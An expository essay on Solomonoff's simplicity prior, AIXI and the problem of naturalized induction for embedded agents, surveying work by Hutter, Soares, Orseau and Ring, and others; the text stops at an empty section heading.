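# Simplicity priors over the environments that might contain an embedded agent

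## What is a simplicity prior over environments?

A simplicity prior is a set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns to hypotheses before seeing any evidence, with more weight on hypotheses that have shorter descriptions. The best-known one is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as part of a general theory of prediction. Its hypotheses are computer programs, and a program of n bits has a weight of 2^(-n). Philosophers and computer scientists treat it as an idealised answer to the old question of how anyone can learn from experience without knowing in advance what sort of world the experience comes from.

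An embedded agent is a reasoner that is physically part of the world it tries to learn about. People are embedded agents, and so is any computer. The usual form of Solomonoff's theory deals with an easier case, in which a predictor receives a stream of data from an environment, meaning whatever produces the observations, described without the agent. An embedded agent's thinking happens in the same world that produces its observations, which raises further problems. A description of the world does not by itself settle which events in it are the agent's observations. The world may also contain several copies of the agent, as well as the computation by which the agent forms its beliefs.

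### Environments and mixtures

If the observations arrive as a string of 0s and 1s, an environment is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next symbol after every possible history. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses a fair coin and a deck of cards as examples. The coin gives heads a probability of one half whatever came before. A deck in a fixed order gives probability one to whichever card is next. If $\mu(x)$ is the probability that environment $\mu$ produces a sequence beginning with the string $x$, then the probability of the symbol $a$ after $x$ is $\mu(xa)/\mu(x)$.

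A Bayesian who does not know which environment is sending the data picks a class of candidates, gives each candidate $\nu$ a positive weight $w_\nu$, and predicts with the weighted average, the Bayes mixture:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

As the data come in, candidates that gave them a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. The reasoner never has to settle on one candidate, but does have to choose a class of candidates and their initial weights. Rathmanner and Hutter require only that the class contain the true environment. A larger class is more likely to contain it, but its members have to share a total probability of one, so each gets less. Solomonoff proposed including everything a computer can generate and setting the weights by program length.

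### Programs as hypotheses

The computer is a monotone Turing machine. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines it as a machine with a one-way read-only input tape, a one-way write-only output tape, and a work tape for intermediate steps. The machine cannot change a symbol once it has written it to the output tape, so it can only add to its output. This makes it suitable for modeling observations, which also arrive in order and do not change afterwards.

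A universal machine can imitate every other machine. To build one, Wood and colleagues list all monotone machines as $T_1, T_2, T_3, \ldots$ and give each machine $T_i$ a code word $I(i)$. When the universal machine $U$ reads $I(i)$ followed by a string $p$, it prints exactly what $T_i$ would print on reading $p$ alone. Similarly, an interpreter for a programming language first reads the text of a program and then the program's input.

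Given a universal machine, a hypothesis about the environment is a program, written as a string of bits on the machine's input tape. One short program prints 010101... forever, and a somewhat longer one prints the binary digits of pi. A program's length depends on the chosen machine's language, and many regard this dependence as the theory's main difficulty.

If every string counted as a separate program, weights of $2^{-n}$ would have an infinite sum, because the $2^n$ strings of each length n would contribute a total of one. Using a prefix-free code, in which no code word is the beginning of another, prevents this. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give the example of a box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. If 0 stands for the carrot, 10 for the apple and 11 for the orange, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to one.

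Kraft's inequality is the general result that the weights of a prefix-free code sum to at most one. If a fair coin is tossed forever and the results are recorded as bits, the probability that the record begins with a particular code word of n bits is $2^{-n}$, which is the word's weight. Since no code word begins another, the record can begin with at most one of them. The events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most one.

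Likewise, only minimal programs for $U$ count. A minimal program for $x$ ends with the last bit the machine reads before printing the last symbol of $x$, and any bits after that are padding. Rathmanner and Hutter use the padding to derive the weights from indifference. Suppose one knows only that the world runs on some program of at most $\ell$ bits, and treats all $2^\ell$ strings of length $\ell$ as equally likely. A program that needs only $k$ bits begins $2^{\ell-k}$ of these strings, one for each way of filling the bits it ignores. Its share is therefore $2^{-k}$, which is larger for shorter programs.

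Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, but that conclusion seems premature. Sunehag and Hutter point out that if each item in the box had its own letter in a three-letter alphabet, indifference would give the carrot a probability of 1/3, whereas the binary code gave it 1/2. Indifference requires a list of alternatives, which the universal machine supplies.

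### The Solomonoff prior, written two ways

The first form is a sum over programs:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ast} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits, and $U(p)=x\ast$ means that $U$, on reading $p$, prints output that begins with $x$. The sum runs over minimal programs. $M(x)$ is thus the probability that $U$ prints output that begins with $x$ if every bit on its input tape is a fair coin flip.

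The shortest of these programs contributes the most, and a program one bit longer contributes half as much. The length of the shortest program that outputs an object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$. Rathmanner and Hutter treat $M(x)$ as roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, warns that the two can differ by more than any constant factor when $K$ is the version of complexity defined for monotone machines.

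$M$ is also not a probability distribution. Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, because they either halt or compute forever without further output. Their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but not towards $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$, so $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$. A function that may lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. It satisfies $\nu(x) \ge \nu(x0)+\nu(x1)$ and assigns the empty string at most one, whereas a probability measure has equality in both places. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that if binary strings can encode anything, they can encode the end of the world too, and he regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity. The loss does little harm to prediction. One can rescale the next-symbol probabilities at every step so that they sum to one, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction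 and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) argues that the rescaled prior predicts just as well.

The second form is a Bayes mixture like the one above, with a particular class and particular weights:

$$\xi_U(x) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

The class $\mathcal{M}$ contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure. A semimeasure $\nu$ is lower semicomputable if some program can produce rising estimates that converge to $\nu(x)$, without indicating how far each estimate is from $\nu(x)$. $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes $\nu$ in this sense.

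A program can list all monotone machines, including those that stop producing output, but no program can list all computable probability measures and nothing else. The prior is therefore built from monotone machines, even though computable probability measures may seem the more natural class. Each machine, with coin flips on its input tape, defines one lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every such semimeasure comes from some machine (with a small exception for the empty string). Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, worked out this framework around 1970 and made Solomonoff's idea rigorous.

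A sum over deterministic programs can amount to a mixture of stochastic environments because the randomness is in the input. For example, a machine that copies its input to its output behaves as a fair coin when its input tape is filled with coin flips. Inside $U$, the hypothesis "fair coin" is therefore a family of programs, each made up of the copier's code word followed by any sequence of coin flips. If the code word has c bits, the family gives each string of n bits a weight of $2^{-c-n}$, which is the prior weight of the hypothesis, $2^{-c}$, times the probability of the data under it, $2^{-n}$.

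Wood and colleagues do this for all machines at once. Every program that produces output has the form $I(i)p$, so the sum over programs splits into a sum over machines:

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_i(x)$$

where $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$ prints $x$ first on coin-flip input. They also prove the converse. Every mixture over $\mathcal{M}$ with positive, lower semicomputable weights is the program-sum prior of some universal machine. For one fixed machine, $M$ and $\xi_U$ agree up to a constant factor.

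### An update, worked through

Suppose two programs, one of 20 bits and one of 30, both print exactly the observations so far. Their prior weights are about one in a million and one in a billion. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability the program assigns to the data. That probability is one for both programs, because both are deterministic and fit the data, so the odds remain $2^{30-20}$, or 1024 to 1, in favor of the shorter program. Further observations that both programs print correctly don't change these odds.

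The short program then continues with 0 and the long one with 1. If these were the only two hypotheses, the reasoner would give 0 a probability of 1024/1025, about 99.9 per cent. If a 1 arrives, that rules out the short program permanently, and the reasoner's preference for simplicity has led it to make one confident wrong prediction.

The odds between probabilistic hypotheses shift more gradually. If the longer hypothesis gives each observation twice the probability that the shorter one does, the odds in favor of the shorter one halve with each observation, and ten observations cancel its ten-bit advantage. Predictions also depend on the total weight of the programs that make them. Together, 1024 different 30-bit programs that all continue with 1 would have exactly the same weight as the single 20-bit program that continues with 0.

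### Dominance and convergence

The case for the Solomonoff prior as a predictor rests on one inequality. A mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. For $M$ this gives

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

for every $\mu$ in the class, in the version that *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* sets out. The name for this property is dominance. However long the data become, $M$ never gives them less than a fixed fraction of the probability that $\mu$ gives them, and the fraction depends only on how complex $\mu$ is.

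Convergence follows in a few lines if the environment is deterministic. Let it print one infinite sequence, and let a program of k bits generate that sequence. The environment gives every initial stretch of the sequence probability one, so $M$ gives every initial stretch at least $2^{-k}$. But the probability of a long stretch is the product of the successive predictions, one for each symbol that actually came. A product of infinitely many factors, none above one, can stay above $2^{-k}$ only if the factors approach one. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $1-z$ never exceeds $-\ln z$, one gets

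$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr) \le k\ln 2$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything before the symbol $x_t$. The left side adds up, over the whole infinite future, the probability that the predictor failed to put on the symbol that came. For a 30-bit environment the total is at most about 21.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a version for environments that involve chance. As Rathmanner and Hutter report it, for any computable $\mu$,

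$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\sum_{x_{1:t}}\mu(x_{<t})\bigl(M(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 < K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

The bracketed term is the gap between the predictor's probability for the next symbol and the true one. The formula squares this gap, averages it over histories drawn from $\mu$, and sums the results over all time. The $O(1)$ term is a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. Since the total is finite, the gap shrinks to zero with $\mu$-probability one. This holds even if the data are not independent or the process is not stationary.

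The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine an environment that repeatedly shows the same picture, whose complexity is about a million bits. The bound is then also on the order of a million, although almost nothing is left to learn after the first showing. They get a tighter bound on future errors by measuring the complexity of the environment given the data so far, and that bound is small here. It grows again if the environment is about to change into something that the past does not help to describe. The prior also gives slightly more probability to changes at times that are simple to describe. After a run of n ones, the probability it gives to a zero is $2^{-K(n)}$ up to a constant factor, so a zero is slightly more likely after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093.

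The true environment's membership in the class enters the proof at exactly one point, where it makes the weight in the dominance inequality positive. Put zero there and the inequality shrinks to the statement that $M(x)$ is at least zero, and the rest of the argument has nothing to work with. The condition that the process behind the data has positive weight in the prior goes by the name of grain of truth, or realizability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states it directly as dominance of the true environment by the mixture, and adds that a weaker relation, absolute continuity, would be enough for convergence. (Absolute continuity means that the mixture gives no event zero probability if the true environment gives it a positive one.)

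Sterkenburg argues that the provable results come from dominance and that Occam's razor adds nothing clear to it. The proof supports him, since one could number the environments in any computable order, give number i the weight $1/(i(i+1))$, and still get convergence to every one of them. Program length affects the size of the bound, so simple environments are quick to learn and complicated ones may take long. Rathmanner and Hutter reply in effect that other reasonable priors lead to bounds that are about the same or weaker. The two points are compatible. Anyone who wants good early predictions, as well as good predictions in the limit, needs a reason to think that the world is simple in the chosen language.

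Some guarantees hold even without a grain of truth. Sterkenburg distinguishes reliability, which is convergence to the truth, from optimality, which is doing nearly as well as any rival in a given pool. If a predictor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the pool by at most the negative logarithm of that predictor's weight. This bound holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss a coin whose bias is an incomputable number. The true environment is not in the class, yet $M$ predicts the coin well because some computable predictor does. The bound does not guarantee that the pool contains a good enough predictor.

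### From prediction to action

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that adds choice to this scheme. It has an output channel for its actions $a$ and a separate input channel for its percepts $e$, each of which consists of an observation and a reward $r$. An environment for AIXI is a machine that reads the actions so far and produces the next percept, and $\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$ is the probability of the percepts given that the agent takes those actions. AIXI averages all lower semicomputable environments of this kind into a mixture $\xi$, with a universal prior for the weights, and after t steps picks the next action by looking ahead to a horizon m:

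$$a_{t+1} = \arg\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Bigl(\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} r_i\Bigr)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The formula alternates between averaging over what the environment might send and choosing the best action in reply, so AIXI plans for everything it might later learn. The actions, to the right of the double bar, are inputs to the hypotheses, so no hypothesis has to explain them. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the buttons and learns about it only from the screen.

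Solomonoff's predictor takes no actions. In the convergence theorem, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the symbols before it, so neither the predictor's computation nor its result affects that probability. An agent inside the world is not separated from it in this way. For AIXI, this undermines a premise the proof requires, that the true environment has positive weight in the prior. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its class, so a world that contained AIXI would get no weight. Anyone who applies the theorem to an agent is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that the predictor is not part of what it predicts.

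## What changes when the agent is part of the environment?

An embedded agent must form hypotheses about a universe, meaning the agent and its environment together, using only its own observations. This problem is called naturalized induction. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger asks for an algorithm that predicts accurately while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as part of the physical world that those hypotheses describe. Solomonoff's predictor is his standard example of the opposite, a "Cartesian" inductor.

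Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks what a precise statement of the problem would have to contain. He starts from the easier problem that Solomonoff solved, and writes it as a test with a score:

$$SI(A)=\sum_{M\in\mathcal{T}}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A)$$

Here $A$ is a prediction algorithm, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of Turing machines that print a stream of bits, and $\langle M\rangle$ is the number of bits needed to specify the machine $M$. $S_M(A)$ is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that $A$ gave to the bits $M$ printed. The highest possible score is zero, which only a perfect predictor gets.

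This formula requires a set of environments, a way of scoring the agent in each, and a distribution that weights the scores. Soares asks how to make the same choices for an agent inside a universe. He regards three questions as open: which universes could contain a given algorithm, what counts as success at learning about one of them, and which simplicity distribution to average over.

### Which universes contain a given agent?

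Solomonoff's test evaluates every algorithm in every environment. Soares thinks it would be strange to keep this rule, because almost no Turing machine embeds a given algorithm. A machine that prints zeros forever, or halts after ten steps, has no part that takes in data and revises a prediction. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, likewise expects almost all random programs to print strings with nothing mind-like about them. One could therefore test an algorithm only on the machines that embed it, but that requires a definition of "embed", and Soares reports that intuitions about this have been hard to formalize.

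For a universe to embed an agent, something in it must run the agent's code. Requiring only that the code appear somewhere as a string of bits is far too lenient. An endless run of coin flips contains every finite string with probability one, so the short program that copies coin flips to its output would qualify, even though nothing in that universe runs the code.

Another approach is to look for a process that gives the same outputs as the agent for the same inputs. Oesterheld (2017) objects in *Naturalized induction* that this definition can't distinguish between algorithms that reach the same result by different steps, such as merge sort and insertion sort, which both put a list in order. It should distinguish between them if the steps affect what the agent experiences. Oesterheld suspects that there may be no objective fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm,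 because he sees no way to test such a claim.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines an embedded automaton for universes with local laws. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. An embedded automaton consists of three finite groups of cells, which hold its input, internal state and output. One function computes the output from the input and the internal state, another computes the next internal state, and the laws of the grid carry out both. If the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can influence the internal state over some number of steps, the automaton relates to the rest of the grid as an ordinary agent relates to an environment it partly observes.

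So an agent inside a universe can have a clean boundary, provided that its inputs include every outside influence on it. If the weather can heat the agent's circuits, for example, that heat must count as an input. The definition also requires choosing a group of cells first. Finding an agent in an arbitrary program, given only the agent's code, would require a general test of which programs a universe runs.

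Soares also worries about whether the set of universes contains the real one. The Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but physicists once thought the world was Newtonian, and an ideal reasoner should be able to handle a surprise that large. Bensinger therefore lists the range of hypotheses as a separate subproblem, which includes cases such as time travel and computation beyond Turing machines.

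### Is the agent's existence evidence?

Suppose that a satisfactory test for embedding exists. One policy is to keep every computable universe in the prior and treat the agent's existence as a piece of evidence. If universe $i$ has prior weight $w_i$ and produces the agent with probability $q_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(i\mid\text{the agent exists})=\frac{w_i\,q_i}{\sum_j w_j\,q_j}$$

Universes that cannot produce the agent drop to zero, and the others gain or lose according to how probable they make it. Take two equally simple universes with random laws, one of which produces the agent half the time and the other once in a million. The odds were even and are now 500,000 to 1. Under this policy, then, the agent's existence is evidence for laws under which something like the agent tends to arise. (Whether a universe with many copies should gain still more is a separate dispute.)

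Conditioning on an agent's actual observation rules out universes without agents, as well as those whose agents don't make that observation, so also conditioning on the existence of an agent changes nothing. Oesterheld gives an example with five equally probable universes. Two contain no agents, and a third contains agents but none that makes the observation. The observation rules out these three, leaving the other two with probability one half each. But in Solomonoff's own scheme, the evidence is only that a certain string was printed, and a program can print the string without containing anyone who reads it.

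The other policy admits only universes that contain the agent. The agent's existence is then certain from the start, so it is not evidence for anything. If every universe is deterministic, the two policies give the same result, because each $q_i$ is zero or one and both policies remove the same programs and leave the ratios among the rest unchanged.

With random laws, the result depends on what counts as a universe. If each of the two random universes above is a single hypothesis, both can contain the agent, so neither is deleted and the odds remain even. That seems wrong, since it ignores a million-to-one coincidence. But in the Solomonoff prior's sum over programs, every sequence of coin flips makes a separate program, and only a millionth of the second universe's weight belongs to programs that contain the agent. Deleting the programs that don't contain it gives 500,000 to 1 again. The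 choice between the policies therefore matters less than it first appears, at least for a prior over deterministic programs.

However, no algorithm could carry out the deletion in advance. Some programs simulate another machine and start the agent only if that machine halts, so deciding whether they contain the agent would require solving the halting problem. This is a mild objection, because the Solomonoff prior is already incomputable.

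A more serious problem affects both policies. A short program can run all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, so it contains every agent that a computer could run. It passes the test of containing the agent and keeps its high weight, but the agent can predict almost nothing from it alone. The agent's existence in a universe is weak evidence unless the hypothesis also has a bridge, a rule that specifies which events in that universe are the agent's observations.

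Oesterheld considers keeping every universe in the prior and never updating on one's existence. The agent reasons as though a non-physical copy of it were present in every universe, so it needs no test for which ones contain it. He illustrates the drawback with two possible universes, each with a similar agent in a room with a button. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of value in universe 1 and destroys 50 in universe 2. The agent knows that it exists in universe 1. If it updates on its existence and does not count the agent in universe 2 as itself, universe 2 has probability zero and pressing is safe. If it never updates, universe 2 remains possible, and at even odds pressing loses 24.5 units on average. The agent then leaves the button alone even when universe 2 obviously contains nobody like it. Oesterheld finds this often counterintuitive, and it does seem a serious drawback to accept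 just to avoid defining when a universe contains the agent.

### When computing changes the outcome

Solomonoff's predictor cannot affect the stream it predicts, so a sum of log probabilities is a fair score. An embedded agent can get a better score by changing the stream. For example, it could cover its camera and then predict a black picture almost perfectly. Soares asks whether an agent should get credit for making its surroundings easier to predict, or for building new sensors, and notes that Solomonoff's prediction problem doesn't settle either question.

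His "Heating Up" game shows that the problem is more basic than the choice of score. An agent faces a box with ten prizes. It can take one prize (action P) or crack the box open and take all ten (action X). To do X, it must first reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute but extremely hard to invert. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward is 1 for P, 10 for X, and 0 if the agent overheats, whichever action it takes.

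Soares argues that no pairing of an agent with one of Hutter's environments reproduces this game, because in AIXI's notation $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ depends on the agent only through its actions. Suppose one agent has the solution stored in memory and another heats up its processor searching for it. Both output X, so every $\nu$ gives them the same chance of reward, but the box rewards only the one that stayed cool. Adding temperature to the list of actions would not help much, since AIXI's formula treats all listed actions as available, and a given machine may have no way to find X while staying cool.

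A hypothesis that fits the game must describe the agent's hardware and how its computation affects its surroundings. This makes it harder to say what the agent could have done. AIXI can feed any sequence of actions into an environment and read off the result. If a deterministic agent is part of a deterministic universe, the universe already fixes its output, and Soares points out that it is unclear what "would happen" if that part of the universe output something else.

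### The agent as bits on a tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already proposed a model without separate actions and observations. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, where the environment can rewrite them, but leave an outside device of unlimited power to run the code. Then they remove the device, so that the universe does the computing as well. What remains of the agent is a string of bits $\pi_t$ on a working tape of the machine that computes the universe. Its value satisfies

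$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the universe turns the earlier contents of the agent's tape into $\pi_t$, $u$ is a utility function, and $\gamma_t$ says how much step $t$ counts. The best agent is the initial string $\pi_1$, up to some maximum length, with the highest value.

One of their illustrations uses the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells that includes a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 at each step the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and if gliders are common, the agent may have to learn to avoid them. Once the square and its surroundings interact, the boundary between them can blur or vanish, and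 $\pi_t$ becomes little more than a label for the part of the universe that the utility function evaluates.

This model can represent the Heating Up game. Here $\rho$ also accounts for heat, and an initial string that overheats has a low value. We are comparing initial strings, so we don't need to ask what the agent could have done.

Soares objects that the model requires a $\rho$ that already expresses one's beliefs about the universe, and so gives little guidance on what those beliefs should be. This seems right as far as priors are concerned. Orseau and Ring suggest treating $\rho$ as a universal semimeasure biased by whatever relevant knowledge people have, but they admit that "we greatly lack insight into" it. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the model includes no equation for computing $\rho$ because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Orseau and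 Ring do ask which universes most probably generated a given set of agent bits, which is close to the question of naturalized induction, but they don't answer it.

Leuenberger tries to fill the gap by conditioning the Solomonoff prior on the agent. He takes a universe's output to be a sequence of mind-states, each an encoding of a whole brain at one moment. Given that the state at position $n$ is the agent's present state $a$, the probability of a sequence beginning with $x$ becomes

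$$P(x\mid \sigma_n=a)=\frac{M(x)\,[x_n=a]}{P(\sigma_n=a)}$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the $n$th state of $x$ is $a$ and 0 otherwise. No other data are necessary, he argues, because everything the agent knows is in its present state.

A condition this detailed carries far more information than the fact that an agent exists. Leuenberger puts the memory capacity of a brain at a petabyte or more (about $8\times10^{15}$ bits), and a program that wrote out a randomly assembled brain state would need a similar number of bits. He expects a real person's brain state to have a much shorter description, consisting of the laws of physics and a program that extracts the brain from the history they generate. If so, the weight that remains after conditioning falls more heavily on universes in which simple laws produced the brain. This comparison depends heavily on the length of the extracting program,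 for which he gives no figure. His construction also replaces the question of what it means to contain an agent with the question of how to extract a mind-state from a physical history.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that Orseau and Ring's model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. For instance, it has no counterpart to the convergence theorem because it doesn't specify how the agent learns. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that the model defines intelligence from the point of view of a super-intelligent designer outside the universe who selects an agent to put in it, whereas an embedded agent has to reason from inside.

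The same difference in viewpoint affects what the model can claim about self-reference. An agent that calculates the consequences of its actions is also calculating the consequences of that calculation. Orseau and Ring say that their framework avoids this issue because it computes the value of each candidate and picks the highest. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, agree that the model fits the real world better than the usual separation of agent and environment. But they show, in one model based on formal logic, that a self-modifying agent that reasons naively about its future versions can put off an important task forever.

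### Its place among the problems of embedded agency

Soares uses "naturalized induction" for the whole problem of learning from inside a universe. Demski and Garrabrant use it more narrowly, for learning models of the world that include the learner. Their survey lists it under a group of problems called embedded world-models. Other groups cover decision-making, building trustworthy successors, and keeping an agent's own subsystems from working against it.

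Many of these problems arise because the agent is smaller than its universe. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an embedded automaton is always limited by the size of its internal state. An agent that cannot hold a full model of its universe does not satisfy realizability, which the convergence theorem assumes. Soares describes a resource-limited Solomonoff inductor that rules out even its own existence. The agent will also need high-level models of things like tables and chairs, which may not fit neatly with its models of atoms. Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might know the exact laws and starting conditions of its universe, but it would still be unable to work out most of their consequences, a problem they call logical uncertainty. Self-reference adds a difficulty that more memory would not solve, because the agent's model is part of the universe and changing the model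 changes the universe it describes.

The problem of naturalized induction, in the narrow sense, would remain even if the agent had room for every model. Its observations are numbers or strings, while the universe it models consists of atoms or cells, which Oesterheld calls a type mismatch. Demski and Garrabrant describe one possible structure for such an agent, with self-knowledge, hypotheses about the universe as seen from outside, and a bridging hypothesis connecting the two. They are not sure this structure is right, and say it is certainly not how they imagine babies learning.

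## How does a hypothesis about a world predict what the agent will see?

A hypothesis about a universe describes everything that happens in it, but an agent observes only a small part. To use the hypothesis to predict what it will see, the agent also needs to know where in the universe it is and how events there reach its senses. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, calls this additional information observer localization. He argues that a physical theory of everything is incomplete without it, and that omitting it does more harm the larger the world a theory describes.

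In Hutter's account, young children believe they are the centre of the world, so they have no location to specify. The geocentric model kept humanity as a whole at the centre. The heliocentric model moved it to one of eight planets, and modern astronomy made the Sun one of a vast number of stars. The newer models predicted much more, but they did not explain why we are on this planet, or near this star, and not another. Multiverse theories make our universe one of many. Lee Smolin suggested, for example, that black holes produce new universes with different properties. His theory implies that a universe like ours exists somewhere, but it predicts little about what we will measure until we specify which universe is ours.

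Hutter's most extreme example is the string 11011100101..., made by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on one after another. A very short program can print it, and every finite string appears in it somewhere. If one could encode the whole history of our universe as a finite string, like a digital film, that string would appear in it too.

Yet the theory that the world is this string predicts nothing. Suppose an agent has observed the string $x$ so far. In the long string, $x is followed by 0 in some places and by 1 in others. The agent's past is the same at all of these places, and the program doesn't specify which one the agent occupies. The theory could make predictions if it included the agent's location. For example, an agent that knew it was at the centre of the segment 001011011 could predict 0010 on its left and 1011 on its right.

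### Hutter's selection rule

Hutter therefore divides a complete hypothesis into two programs. The first, $q$, prints a universe $u$. The second, $s$, reads $u$ and prints the observations $o$ of one observer inside it:

$$U(q)=u,\qquad U(s,u)=o$$

He assumes that an observer's whole experience is a single string of bits that grows with time, like the file a robot's camera records. The program $s$ specifies the camera's position, its orientation, and what it can detect. Electrons need no special treatment, because the camera only films the display of an instrument that detects them.

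A pair $(q,s)$ is acceptable if its output agrees with every bit the observer has recorded so far. Among the acceptable pairs, the rule selects the one that minimises

$$\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s)$$

To forecast, one lets the two programs run past the present and reads off what they print.

Under this rule, the string of all binary numbers changes from being the shortest theory to being the longest. Its $q$ is tiny, but its $s$ must specify where in the string our universe is. The encoded history $u$ is number $u$ in the string, just as 1101 is the thirteenth number and thirteen in binary is 1101. Its address is therefore as long as the history itself, so the theory saves nothing over writing out the history in full.

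In an ordinary universe, a location takes few bits to specify. Hutter estimates that there are about $10^{11}$ galaxies with $10^{11}$ stars each, and that roughly three times as many stars have existed as exist now. The program $q$ determines when each star forms, so $s$ can sort the stars by formation date and pick out the Sun by its position in that order. Specifying a position up to $3\times10^{22}$ takes about 75 bits. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one person among seven billion, for a total of 111 bits.

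For comparison, Hutter guesses that a program for the Standard Model and gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Even the shorter program would have 16,000 bits, so the location adds less than one per cent. He adds that $s$ could instead give coordinates in space and time, which would take more bits but still very few. A rough calculation supports him, since the visible universe is about $10^{62}$ Planck lengths across and $10^{61}$ Planck times old (the tiny natural units of quantum gravity), and picking out one cell of that size takes a little over 800 bits.

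In a prior that weights an $n$-bit program by $2^{-n}$, 111 bits reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about $2.6\times10^{33}$. Despite this penalty, a theory that put the observer at the centre could compete only if it described the same observations with at most 111 extra bits, which it could not do if it had to list the motions of the sky one by one. A simplicity prior can therefore give more weight to a large universe in which we occupy an unremarkable place.

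The 111 bits are only part of $s$, however. They are enough only if $s$ can already recognize a star, a planet and a person in the output of a physics program, which may be a record of quantum fields. Hutter's formal definition of $s$ includes perception, but he leaves it out of this estimate and gives no figure for its length. The code for perception could well be longer than the address.

### Trading physics against location

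Hutter applies the rule to the old dispute between the geocentric and heliocentric models, with all the astronomical tables available in 1600 as the data. Astronomers made these tables from the Earth, so a geocentric model $q^G$ describes them more or less directly and its observer program $s^G$ can be short. A heliocentric model $q^H$ gives positions relative to the Sun, and $s^H$ has to convert them into positions in the Earth's sky. If both models fit perfectly, the heliocentric one is better exactly when

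$$\text{Length}(q^G)-\text{Length}(q^H) > \text{Length}(s^H)-\text{Length}(s^G)$$

The left side is the number of bits saved in the astronomy, and the right side is the number of bits the conversion adds. Suppose dropping the geocentric model's many fitted parameters saves 300 bits and the conversion adds 100. The heliocentric model is then simpler by 200 bits overall, even though it predicts nothing new.

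Neither model fitted the tables perfectly. Hutter handles imperfect theories by adding a table of corrections, $b$, for the bits that the theory gets wrong, and minimising $\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(b)+\text{Length}(s)$. The heliocentric model eventually became more accurate, so it needs fewer corrections and its advantage grows.

Theories that involve chance need a different third term. Let $Q$ give each universe a probability, and let $S$ give the probability of each observation within a universe. Together they give the data a probability $P(o)=\sum_u S(o\mid u)\,Q(u)$, and the quantity to minimise is

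$$\text{Length}(Q)+\text{Length}(S)+|\log_2 P(o)|$$

The last term is the number of bits needed to record what happened, given the probabilities. If the data are the binary digits of pi, the theory that they are coin flips is very short but needs one more bit for every digit. A program that computes pi is longer but needs no extra bits to record the digits, so its total is smaller once there are enough of them.

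Quantum theory makes this third term enormous, because each random outcome adds to it. Postulating a multiverse in which every outcome occurs in some branch would move these bits from the chance term to the location term but leave the total nearly the same, because $s$ would then have to specify which branch the observer is in. Specifying a branch of probability $P$ takes about $|\log_2 P|$ bits.

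### The universe that runs every program

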